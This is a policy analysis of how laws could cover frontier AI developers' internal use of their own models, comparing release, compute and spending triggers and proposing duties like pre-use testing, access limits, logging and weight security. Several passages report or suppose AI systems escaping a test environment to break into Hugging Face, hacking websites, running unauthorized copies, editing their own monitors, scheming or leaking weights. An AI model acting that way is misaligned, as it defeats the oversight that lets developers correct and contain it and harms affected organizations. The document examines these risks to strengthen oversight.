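# Regulating AI Developers' Internal Use of Their Own Models, Including for AI Research

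## What internal deployment is, and why release-based rules can miss it

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for working use only inside the organization that built it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do this routinely. Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals use new models for their own software and experiments, and increasingly to help build the next models. Customers get access later, sometimes many months later, and some models are never released to them.

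Most product rules begin to apply when somebody sells or releases the product. Legislators have largely taken the same approach to AI, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the rules even if it is the most capable in existence. Researchers and lawmakers now disagree about whether the law should instead place duties on the developer as an organization. Much of the disagreement is factual. People differ on how much risk internal use creates, whether anyone can say where research ends and regulated use begins, and how a regulator could find out what a company is running.

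### The definition

The usual definition of internal deployment comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) keeps this idea and distinguishes internal deployment from external release and development. In external release, customers, the public or another third party get access. In development, engineers are still building the tool and nobody relies on it yet. An internally deployed system is already doing useful work, but only for the company that made it.

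*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment by task. A model counts if it does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can use it too. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues worry that the usual definition, which covers only models used "exclusively" inside the company, leaves out models that do safety-critical work there merely because outsiders can also use them. For example, Anthropic sells its coding tool, Claude Code, to customers and can also connect it to its own private code.

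The objection is a good one, but much of it depends on treating a system as the same thing as a model. Stix and colleagues use "system" to mean the trained model together with its prompts, databases and other settings. Suppose a company sells a model and also runs it in-house with the content filters off and a connection to the training cluster. By their definition, the in-house version is a separate system that only the company has. The narrower definition therefore works well enough when applied to systems rather than models.

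*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats "internal deployment" as an umbrella term. The term covers both a chatbot that drafts emails for the sales team and an agent that launches training runs. Nearly all of the policy debate is about systems like the agent.

### One model, from checkpoint to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a convenient example because the company published dates. During training, engineers save copies of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. These copies are called checkpoints, or "snapshots" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The company tested several snapshots, along with a "helpful only" version that had no safeguards. Up to this point the model was in development. Staff were examining it, but the company did not depend on it for ordinary work.

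Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before opening it to widespread use by staff. Anthropic feared that the model might damage the company's infrastructure. The review went well, and internal deployment began on February 24, when an early version became available inside the company.

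However, Anthropic's staff were using early versions of the model while others were still developing later ones. Charnock and colleagues quote the company's description of the model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Companies also use such models for AI research, among other work. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. Using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems is called automated AI R&D.

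Anthropic released the model externally six weeks after February 24, but only to a small number of partner organizations and only for defensive cybersecurity, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general availability. In June 2026 Anthropic released a newer model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has added safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to trusted partners.

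Six weeks is short compared with some earlier cases. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release, and its speech model Voice Engine for more than a year. They also point to the company Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. If it sticks to that plan, it will keep every earlier model in-house.

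### How internal systems differ from released ones

A company that offers a model to the public normally trains it to refuse harmful requests and adds content filters and usage limits. Kwon and Casper report that researchers inside the company often work with helpful-only versions, which comply with any request. This is partly because the company knows its employees, and because refusals get in the way of research, including safety research. Stix and colleagues add a less reassuring reason, which is that safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable, and the company's reputation is less at risk when customers can't see what the model does.

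Permissions differ too, and probably matter more. A public chatbot cannot run code on its maker's servers, but an internal research system may be able to read the company's private code, edit experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that a system could hold such permissions over its own weights, the tools that monitor it, or its successor. Employees also have more power over an internal system. Some can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, and a disloyal employee could use that access to make the system serve their own ends.

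Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of this happens. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues acknowledged that their account was speculative and that there was no public evidence about what internal systems could access. A little evidence is public now. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic came to use the model broadly, often with "greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than it had allowed earlier models. ("Affordances" here means the tools and resources a system can act with.) This shows one leading developer widening permissions as its models improve, but it does not show how much internal permissions differ from those customers get.

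Internal systems can also change more often than released ones. Customers build products on a released model and want it to stay the same, so developers issue numbered versions. Internal systems face no comparable pressure to stay fixed. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, for example by training it further on company data or connecting it to a new tool. No single change looks important, but by March the system may be rather different from the one assessed in January. Teams can also split one system into several variants that then develop separately.

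An internal system has no outside users to notice its faults. When a public model misbehaves, customers complain, researchers investigate and competitors publicize the problem. In early 2025, for instance, journalists reported that the system prompt of Grok 3, a public model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had for a time included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. If Grok 3 had been an internal tool, the discovery would have depended on an employee. Invited testers can fill part of this gap, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organizations. But the company decides whom to invite, and a handful of evaluators will not find everything that millions of users would.

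### Four kinds of legal trigger

Whether a law covers internal deployment depends on its trigger, the fact that makes a legal duty apply. Two American proposals from early December 2026 use different triggers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A company could therefore use an unapproved model for its own research indefinitely. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment, and so before that research starts.

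| Trigger | The duty starts when | Example | Effect on a model kept in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or sale | someone outside the company gets access | MONITOR Act | No duty |
| Use | the model goes to work, inside or outside | SAFE AI Act draft | Duty applies once use begins |
| Model property | the model crosses a measurable line, such as an amount of training compute | Threshold of 10^26 operations | Duty applies, even if nobody uses the model |
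| Developer property | the company meets a test of its own, such as size or spending | Duties on "large frontier developers" in California and New York | Duty applies, whichever model is involved |

Release is a convenient trigger for regulation because everyone can see it happen. Internal use is closer to the source of the risk but much harder to define, since someone has to decide when testing a model becomes relying on it. The California and New York laws both require a review of risk assessments before a developer uses a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively".

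Among model properties, lawmakers have favoured training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with 10^26 operations as the common threshold. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, and a model can also gain ability after training if the company lets it use more computation on each problem.

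A test based on the developer avoids having to classify every model and every use. This is a large part of the argument for entity-based regulation, in which a company's features trigger rules that cover its activities as a whole. But the test determines only who must comply, so the statute must still specify what the company must do and when. In practice, drafters combine triggers, and a law can have a broad trigger for some duties and a narrow one for the most important duty.

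### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for advanced AI, meaning systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a covered developer broadly, as anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to begin a training run. Section 4(a) would require every covered developer to take part in the program and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

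Section 4(b) forbids anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with section 4(a). But the bill defines "deploy" to mean "release, sell, or otherwise provide access" to the system "outside the custody of the developer". A company could train a model well above the threshold, spend a year using it to design a successor, and then delete it without ever deploying it under this definition. The ban would not apply until the company began selling the successor.

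Section 4(c) of the bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violating either subsection, so a developer that refused a request for the weights of an in-house model would be liable even if it never released anything. Kwon and Casper therefore overstate the case when they conclude, in their summary comparison of the laws, that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems a company uses only internally. There is some doubt about whether a model built purely for internal research is "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", though they think it arguably is.

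Their better point is that the Department can only request materials from companies it knows are covered, and a model that stays in-house gives no outward sign that it exists. The Department might therefore never impose the fine.

The ban is also weaker than it sounds, even for released models. To comply with section 4(a), a developer must take part in testing and supply information. The bill sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The ban gives the government leverage to make companies take part in testing, but not for models that stay in-house.

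The bill's narrow definition of "deploy" doesn't fit well with its own list of concerns. The program is supposed to collect data on systems that deceive their operators, subvert oversight or escape control, and to report to Congress on "automated AI development capabilities". All of these can arise before any customer has access to a system. Expanding the definition to include internal use would close this gap in the bill's text, but it would require deciding when internal use begins.

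The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and committee member Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). In September its two sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked public websites. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled no action on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on this or the other AI bills then before Congress (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). By December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three "serious" frontier AI bills, and S. 2938 was not one of them. Unless both chambers pass it first, it will lapse when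 the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

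## The case for regulating the developer as an organization

Congress could fix the Hawley–Blumenthal bill by redefining one word, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want a larger change. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, they say they think lawmakers should base regulation on the companies that build the most powerful AI models, rather than on the models or their uses.

Their paper makes two proposals. The first is that a feature of the company, such as its yearly research spending, should decide whether the law applies. The second is that the law's duties should cover the company's risky activities as a whole, including some that have little to do with any particular model. A legislature could adopt either proposal without the other.

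The proposals apply only to frontier developers, which the paper puts at five to ten American firms. They don't cover systems that do a single job, such as facial recognition. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the main purpose of regulation, for now, is to find out how large the risks are. A law with that purpose can't sensibly apply only after somebody has proved a system dangerous.

### The trouble with counting compute

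*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why training compute was once a good target for regulators. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining takes so many chips and so much energy that a government could see who was scaling up. Scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, also made it possible to predict roughly how capable the resulting model would be.

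Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence that this has changed is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024 alongside its larger o1. OpenAI trained both models to reason before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. They base this on a Microsoft paper's estimate of the model's size, and they admit that the estimate could be wrong.

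SB 1047's drafters anticipated this problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) recounts that the May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which might have included o1-mini. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a cost floor of $100 million, which helps avoid covering too many models but not too few.

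A model's abilities also depend on inference compute, the computation it uses while answering. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a model that reasons at length or tries many times might need only 10^24 training operations to gain an ability that would take 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. Ansari surveys three threshold regimes, in the EU, the United States and Britain, and none attaches any duty to inference. This gap may be widest inside companies, since a developer can let its own model work on a research problem for longer than most customers would pay for.

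The best evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's view came out after their paper. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although GPT-5 was better at tasks such as coding. In Epoch's simplified calculation, a company using the new reasoning techniques could cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million, still spend $2 million on the later stages, and get the same performance. Meanwhile, OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, so anyone watching only the final training run would have wrongly thought that the company was slowing down.

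However, a model can use less compute than its predecessor and still exceed a legal threshold. Epoch AI also expected the dip to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably needing more compute than GPT-4.5. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the strongest models will probably pass today's thresholds, but object that weaker models will pass them too. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first model in its data to exceed 10^26 operations, in February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

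A regulator could keep raising the threshold, but the precedents are not encouraging. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many operations they could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric became obsolete and, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls were ineffective at best for several years. Changing a federal rule can take from several months to several years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

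A compute threshold also requires rules about what to count. Developers often train models on synthetic data, meaning examples that another model has generated. Should the compute used to generate those examples count? If a training run crashes and engineers restart it from a checkpoint, does the lost work count? Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such questions have many reasonable answers, that different states would choose different ones, and that companies would arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

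The most important of their counting questions for internal use is whether a model is covered because a covered model designed its architecture, the basic design of a neural network. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, enough for the law to cover it. The company never releases the model, but uses it to find a better architecture. It then trains a second model on the new design with only 5 × 10^25 operations. The second model is better than the first but falls below the threshold, so it is covered only if it inherits coverage from the first. Does it still inherit coverage if human researchers did half the design work? And if the second model designs a third, does the third inherit coverage too?

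A company that automates its research could raise these questions with every generation of models. If the law covers the company, nobody has to answer them, because all three models belong to the same developer. I find this the most persuasive part of the case against using compute as a trigger.

A trigger based instead on dangerous properties themselves, such as a tendency to deceive, would be hard to apply. Researchers disagree about how to measure these properties, which are hardest to assess during training, when they are most likely to form. Such a trigger would also discourage developers from looking for these properties, because a company would come under regulation only if it found them.

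### What rules on use can reach

Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly use the term "use-based regulation" for rules on what customers do with AI, such as screening job applicants. They object mainly that these rules apply too late. If a model learns to deceive people, it probably learns this in training, and the business that later buys access has little chance of noticing and might even be deceived itself.

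They also think use-based rules burden the wrong people. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems affecting people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that, on their reading, a small firm posting a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the post.

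These are reasonable criticisms of HB 1709, but they apply less well to a rule on a developer's own use of its models. When a company uses a new model on its training code, the developer is also the user. It has the weights, the training records and the staff who built the model, so it is better placed than anyone else to find a fault. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a use-based rule could address some of the risks of a developer using its model to trade on financial markets.

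The objection about timing is partly right, because a model could cause trouble during training or testing, before anyone says that use has begun. But a duty to test before internal use would still apply well before release, and Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a developer can carry out such a check.

### Risks that belong to no single model

Even a perfect test of every model would miss some dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that discovers a powerful new training method and guards it badly. A foreign government steals the method and uses it to train its own models. The developer's models may be harmless, and a rule about their properties would not have helped. The same is true of a company that vets its staff poorly and hires someone who sabotages its safety systems, or one that quietly abolishes an internal safeguard against such failures.

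Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In another example, a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent with no knowledge of secret data on biological threats, and a much weaker model with some of that knowledge. An evaluator who tested them one at a time might pass both. Whether anyone can combine them depends on how the company controls access to them. Many small models working in parallel raise a similar problem, since each may fall below a regulatory compute threshold even if their combined abilities would seem to warrant regulation.

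Faults can spread inside a company too. A developer might use a misaligned model to train new models or to monitor the company's security. The models and systems it had affected would then matter more than the original model.

These cases are all hypothetical, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely they are. It also says it is "not obvious how, if at all" to regulate practices such as the handling of algorithmic secrets. Still, the cases show that a law confined to the properties of models would leave gaps. They support company-wide duties but give no particular reason to prefer a spending trigger, because lawmakers could use training compute to decide which companies to cover and then regulate those companies' security, staffing and internal safeguards.

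### Banks and drugs

American law already bases many rules for banks and insurers on the size or other features of the firm, while drug regulation begins with the individual drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how risk changes over time. Once a manufacturer has shipped a pill, the company's later actions usually can't make that pill more dangerous. But a bank's products depend on what the bank keeps doing, and a failure in its processes "can turn a safe financial product into a high-risk one overnight".

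They think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. A widely used model constantly faces new attacks, and its safety depends on continuous monitoring. The comparison with banks suits internal deployment even better, because a model kept in-house is never a finished product like a pill that has shipped. Its developer can change it on any day, and Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system and then adjusts it daily.

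The comparison with banks is weaker as an argument for measuring size. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny under federal law, and assets are a fairly direct measure of the danger, since the failure of a bank that large would damage many others. An AI company's research budget is a less direct measure. It shows roughly how much the company could build, but two companies with equal budgets might have very different models and security.

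### The billion-dollar trigger

The paper offers sample statutory wording that defines a "covered frontier developer" as any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research is work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of broad abilities comparable to or better than a typical human's. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that the figure and the wording are only illustrations.

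This wording doesn't depend on release, so it would still cover a developer that kept every model in-house. Money spent running those models on AI research would presumably count towards the billion, since the definition includes "any activity" meant to develop advanced models. Because the wording also refers to planned spending, the law could apply before the money is spent, though a regulator would have to rely largely on the company's own account of its plans.

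Legislators could base the trigger only on spending on compute, or they could combine a spending test with a compute test and cover companies that meet either one or only those that meet both. They could also impose company-wide duties on any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this last option a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the problems of counting compute. California's current law uses both compute and revenue. Michigan's House Bill 4668 does not use compute. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill applies to a company that spent $100 million or more over the past year and put at least $5 million into one model.

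The paper deliberately leaves open what covered companies should have to do. It lists possibilities without endorsing them, ranging from disclosure, through risk plans, a chief risk officer and outside auditors, to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear power plants.

One argument for company-based duties is that they are easier to write. A law that requires a report on each "new model" has to define one, and developers constantly adjust and combine the models they have. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system they are "training, storing, or deploying", and also whenever they make a decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. These duties would apply however a company divided its systems into models.

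This wording covers in-house systems, but not every organization-level law would. Another example in the paper would require developers to publish a model spec, a document describing how a model should behave, for every model "made available to the public". A company that met the spending test but had only internal models would not have to publish one.

### Three invented companies

Consider how the triggers would apply to three imaginary developers.

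Alder spends $6 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses it to help design the next one, and has released nothing. Birch is a startup that spends $150 million a year. It spent $20 million of this on a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, which it sells and which performs nearly as well as the best. Cedar is an established technology company that spends $2 billion a year trying to build general-purpose models. It also sells its models, but they are mediocre, and none was trained with more than 5 × 10^25 operations.

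| Developer | Spending above $1 billion a year | A model above 10^26 operations | Any general-purpose model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: large budget, no releases | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Birch: small budget, strong model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Cedar: large budget, modest models | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

Alder is the company that a law about internal use most needs to cover, and only the release trigger fails to cover it. The compute trigger looks better than the spending trigger here because it does not cover Cedar.

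The following year, Alder's model finds a more efficient architecture, and Alder uses it to train a stronger successor with 8 × 10^25 operations. If the law attaches duties only to models above the compute threshold, those duties don't apply to the successor. A spending trigger would still cover Alder, as would the mixed version, in which one model above the threshold brings the whole company under the law. The mixed version would fail only for a company that reached the frontier without ever training a model above the threshold.

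Birch meets neither the spending trigger nor the compute trigger, so no combination of the two would cover it. A law that required both would cover only Alder, and a law that required either would cover Alder and Cedar. Michigan's lower figures would cover all three companies, but also many more small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid that, partly to spare startups and partly because government has few people with the expertise to supervise AI developers.

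### Cheap models and corporate restructuring

Birch illustrates the objection that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan most. As costs fall, companies far below the threshold will be able to build systems that only the largest could build before. Epoch AI estimates that frontier capabilities will likely become widely available in less than a year. If one of them is the ability to help make a biological weapon, a law covering ten rich companies won't keep that capability from spreading.

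Ball and Ramakrishnan largely accept this, but reply that frontier companies will still pose their own risks, which somebody will need to investigate, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They say they have no very good answer for how to regulate the many dangerous systems behind the frontier.

The objection has less force for internal use in AI research, because a company also needs money to run the model and test its ideas. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI. Birch may have a model nearly as good as Alder's, but it can't afford to run thousands of copies on research or test many of their ideas. Spending is therefore a better guide to how fast a company could automate its research than to how dangerous its product is. Spending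 could become a less reliable guide if AI systems learn to do the same research with far fewer experiments.

A company might also try to split itself up. Alder could divide its $6 billion among seven subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with such schemes before. Banking rules test for common control, labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer, and courts sometimes "pierce the veil" by disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a sham would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

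That seems right for subsidiaries, provided the statute requires regulators to add their spending together. The sample wording refers only to "an individual or entity" and doesn't require this. A harder case would be two companies with separate owners that divide the research by contract, since a test of common control might not cover them.

A company could also escape regulation less visibly, through its bookkeeping. Large technology companies use the same chips for many purposes, and somebody has to decide which costs count as AI research. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI compute, but guesses that their frontier labs use only about half of what their parent companies have. The rest goes to other uses, such as cloud customers and recommender systems. Outside estimates can provide a rough check, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users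 explorer* (2026) announced figures for the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Regulators could use such figures to catch a company that spent $8 billion and reported $800 million, but the figures would be little use against one that spent $1.1 billion and reported $950 million.

### Is size a good guide to danger?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Newsom's request, concludes that generic developer-level thresholds are "generally undesirable". It points to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built a highly influential model, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by measures such as headcount. A threshold based on company size could also cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

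Much of this does not apply to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. The working group warns against "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, but a test based on spending on advanced AI research takes those specifics into account. A supermarket chain with a chatbot would not spend anywhere near $1 billion on such research. The point about DeepSeek is harder to answer, because a company that does strong work cheaply will fall below any high spending threshold.

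The working group is not enthusiastic about compute either, and would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, defend compute more firmly. They judge a trigger by whether it tracks risk, resists evasion, is clear to the companies concerned and can adapt over time. They argue that compute does well on the first three, and that for any fixed amount of inference compute, a model trained with more compute tends to do better. They would pair it with capability tests.

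By Arnold and Bernardo's criteria, a spending trigger probably tracks the risk of a particular model less closely than a compute trigger does, and the accounting involved makes it less clear. It should stay useful for longer, though, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their training methods. Neither document assesses a trigger based on AI research spending, so the disagreement with Ball and Ramakrishnan is smaller than the main conclusions suggest.

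Testing for capability directly would resolve both the Birch and Cedar cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, which would include Birch's model and probably exclude Cedar's. But it acknowledges that cruder measures such as compute and spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Outsiders also can't run the benchmarks on a model kept in-house. The regulator would depend on Alder to report how capable its model was, and would need some other reason to ask Alder in the first place, which Alder's spending could provide.

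Any rule for which companies the law covers will include some that pose little danger and miss others that pose more. How much this matters depends on what the law requires. If Cedar were included by mistake, it could write a yearly report on its internal systems at modest cost, but getting a licence for every training run would be expensive.

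## The duties that could govern internal use

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Most proposals for doing this amount to six duties. A company would have to assess a model's risks before using it, limit who and what can use it, monitor its AI agents, protect its model weights and research secrets, make named people responsible, and keep the government informed.

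The risk assessment depends on safety tests that researchers are still developing. Most of the others need only records, permissions and people responsible for them, so a legislature could impose these duties now.

### A risk assessment before first use

Stix and colleagues want companies to test a model before staff start relying on it, rather than waiting until release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gets the same result by defining "deployment" as both internal and external use. Its safety standards and government examinations therefore apply even to a model that never leaves the company.

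The duty is meant to stop a company from connecting a new model to its code and servers before anyone has checked what the model can do. Under ARI's blueprint, each developer would publish a framework covering five risks: weapons capable of mass casualties, hacking, automated AI R&D, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests for it, why those tests are good enough, what result would force it to act, and when it would notify the federal government. The framework would also state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. The blueprint suggests halting the work while people disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

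Suppose Alder, the invented company that spends $6 billion a year and releases nothing, has a new model that can run long research projects unaided. If Alder's framework lists this capability as a threshold, the company would have to put the matching safeguards in place before its researchers could use the model. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) would also have Alder write a new report whenever a "substantially more capable or riskier" model enters internal use, arguing that the model is safe. They think the report can usually focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. That would save a lot of work at a company with dozens of variants, but someone would still have to decide when a system that changes daily has become "substantially" more capable.

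The main cost is delay. Alder's budget comes to about $16 million a day, so a 24-hour review like Anthropic's would cost roughly that much if all research stopped. In practice it would cost far less, because staff could carry on with the previous model. A month of testing would be more serious, especially if rivals did not have to do the same. (Some proposals would add a fixed waiting period on top of the testing.)

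Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are imperfect. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if it finds none, the testers may have failed to bring one out, or the model may behave differently when doing real work.

Testing can be dangerous too. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house, the models escaped the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls this the most prominent of several recent incidents. A duty to test models before internal use would not have prevented it, since the models escaped during a test. Containment rules would have to cover testing too.

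### Who and what may use the model

Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access for staff and AI agents. The company would write down who may use each internal system and for what, and give each person or agent only the permissions their work requires. At Alder, a few dozen safety researchers might have access to the version that never refuses a request, while everyone else uses one with safeguards. A coding agent could propose changes to the training code, but a person would have to approve them, and no agent could edit the software that monitors it.

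*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the failures that such limits could help prevent. People might steal, misuse or sabotage a model. Acharya and Delaney also raise the possibility that future models could run unauthorized copies of themselves on the company's servers or corrupt the development of later models.

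A company can limit a model's access without first deciding whether the model has bad intentions. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) advises organizations that use AI in sensitive settings, such as government agencies and their contractors, to treat models as possible insider threats. The official definitions quoted in the memorandum cover harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so they include an employee who leaks a secret by accident. By the same reasoning, they would include an agent that deletes a security check because it misunderstood its task.

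The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists several established controls for AI agents, including sandboxes (isolated environments in which an agent runs) and "least-privilege" access. It calls these controls "deterministic". A file permission, for example, blocks an agent every time, whatever the agent is trying to do.

However, access limits could slow research considerably. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* describes how companies reduce the risk from their own engineers by building a set of known-safe actions, so that engineers rarely need the power to run any code they like on live machines. This works less well for a research agent that has to write and run new code all day. A commenter on the post noted that wherever AI systems lack an employee's privileges, "humans turn into a bottleneck".

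Access limits would therefore most hinder the work a company most wants to automate, which is also the work that most worries safety researchers. Managers would be under constant pressure to grant exceptions, so an inspector would probably learn more from the list of exceptions than from the policy.

### Logs and monitoring

In April 2025, Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, made an early case for monitoring in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. Based on public materials, he worried that companies left most of their internal AI use unmonitored, even when models were writing security-critical code or analysing the results of safety tests. He compared AI companies to biology labs, because an AI system might escape by weakening the security code meant to contain it, much as a pathogen can leak out of a lab. A carmaker, by contrast, can drive a faulty prototype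 around its own campus without endangering pedestrians elsewhere.

At a minimum, Adler wants companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of misbehaviour such as scheming (secretly working against the developer's aims), and follow up on anything worrying. He thinks companies will probably soon need real-time controls that can intervene in the most urgent cases. A review the next morning might catch an agent's quiet change to training data in time to undo it, but it would come too late if an agent had already sent secrets out of the company.

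Companies have done more since Adler wrote. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 post by OpenAI on how it monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment. But according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester whom the evaluation organization METR placed inside Anthropic found overly broad permissions and some work that escaped monitoring.

Logs also help after an incident, because a company that cannot reconstruct where an agent went will not know whom to warn. OpenAI later disclosed that the July incident had affected a second organization. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, thinks the disclosure matters mainly for what it reveals about problems of governance, oversight and evidence.

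Logs are fairly cheap to store but not to review. A large company's agents would produce far more text than its staff could read, so another AI system would have to do most of the first reading. That takes computing power, and people would still have to investigate the system's alerts. The company would also need to limit who could read the logs, because they would put much of its unpublished research in one place and record what its employees had been doing.

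### Weights and research secrets

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can run it without the developer's safeguards. Acharya and Delaney think the industry's current security is probably not enough to stop the most capable attackers, including foreign governments. They also worry that a future model might leak its own weights. They recommend learning from the strict security practices in nuclear and biological research.

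For weights, Stix and colleagues set a more specific target of Security Level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organization. At that level, a company should be able to stop most routine operations by the world's leading state hacking groups. To reach it, Alder would have to keep the weights in as few places as possible, restrict which people and programs could read them, vet its staff, and hire outsiders to try to break in. Security firms have long experience with staged break-ins, so a regulator could trust the results more than those of a test for deception.

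Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. The weights of a frontier model are a very large file, and a company can restrict and record attempts to copy it. A new training method may fit in a few sentences, which an employee can remember and take to another job. Alder could tell fewer people about each method, but its researchers would then find it harder to build on each other's work.

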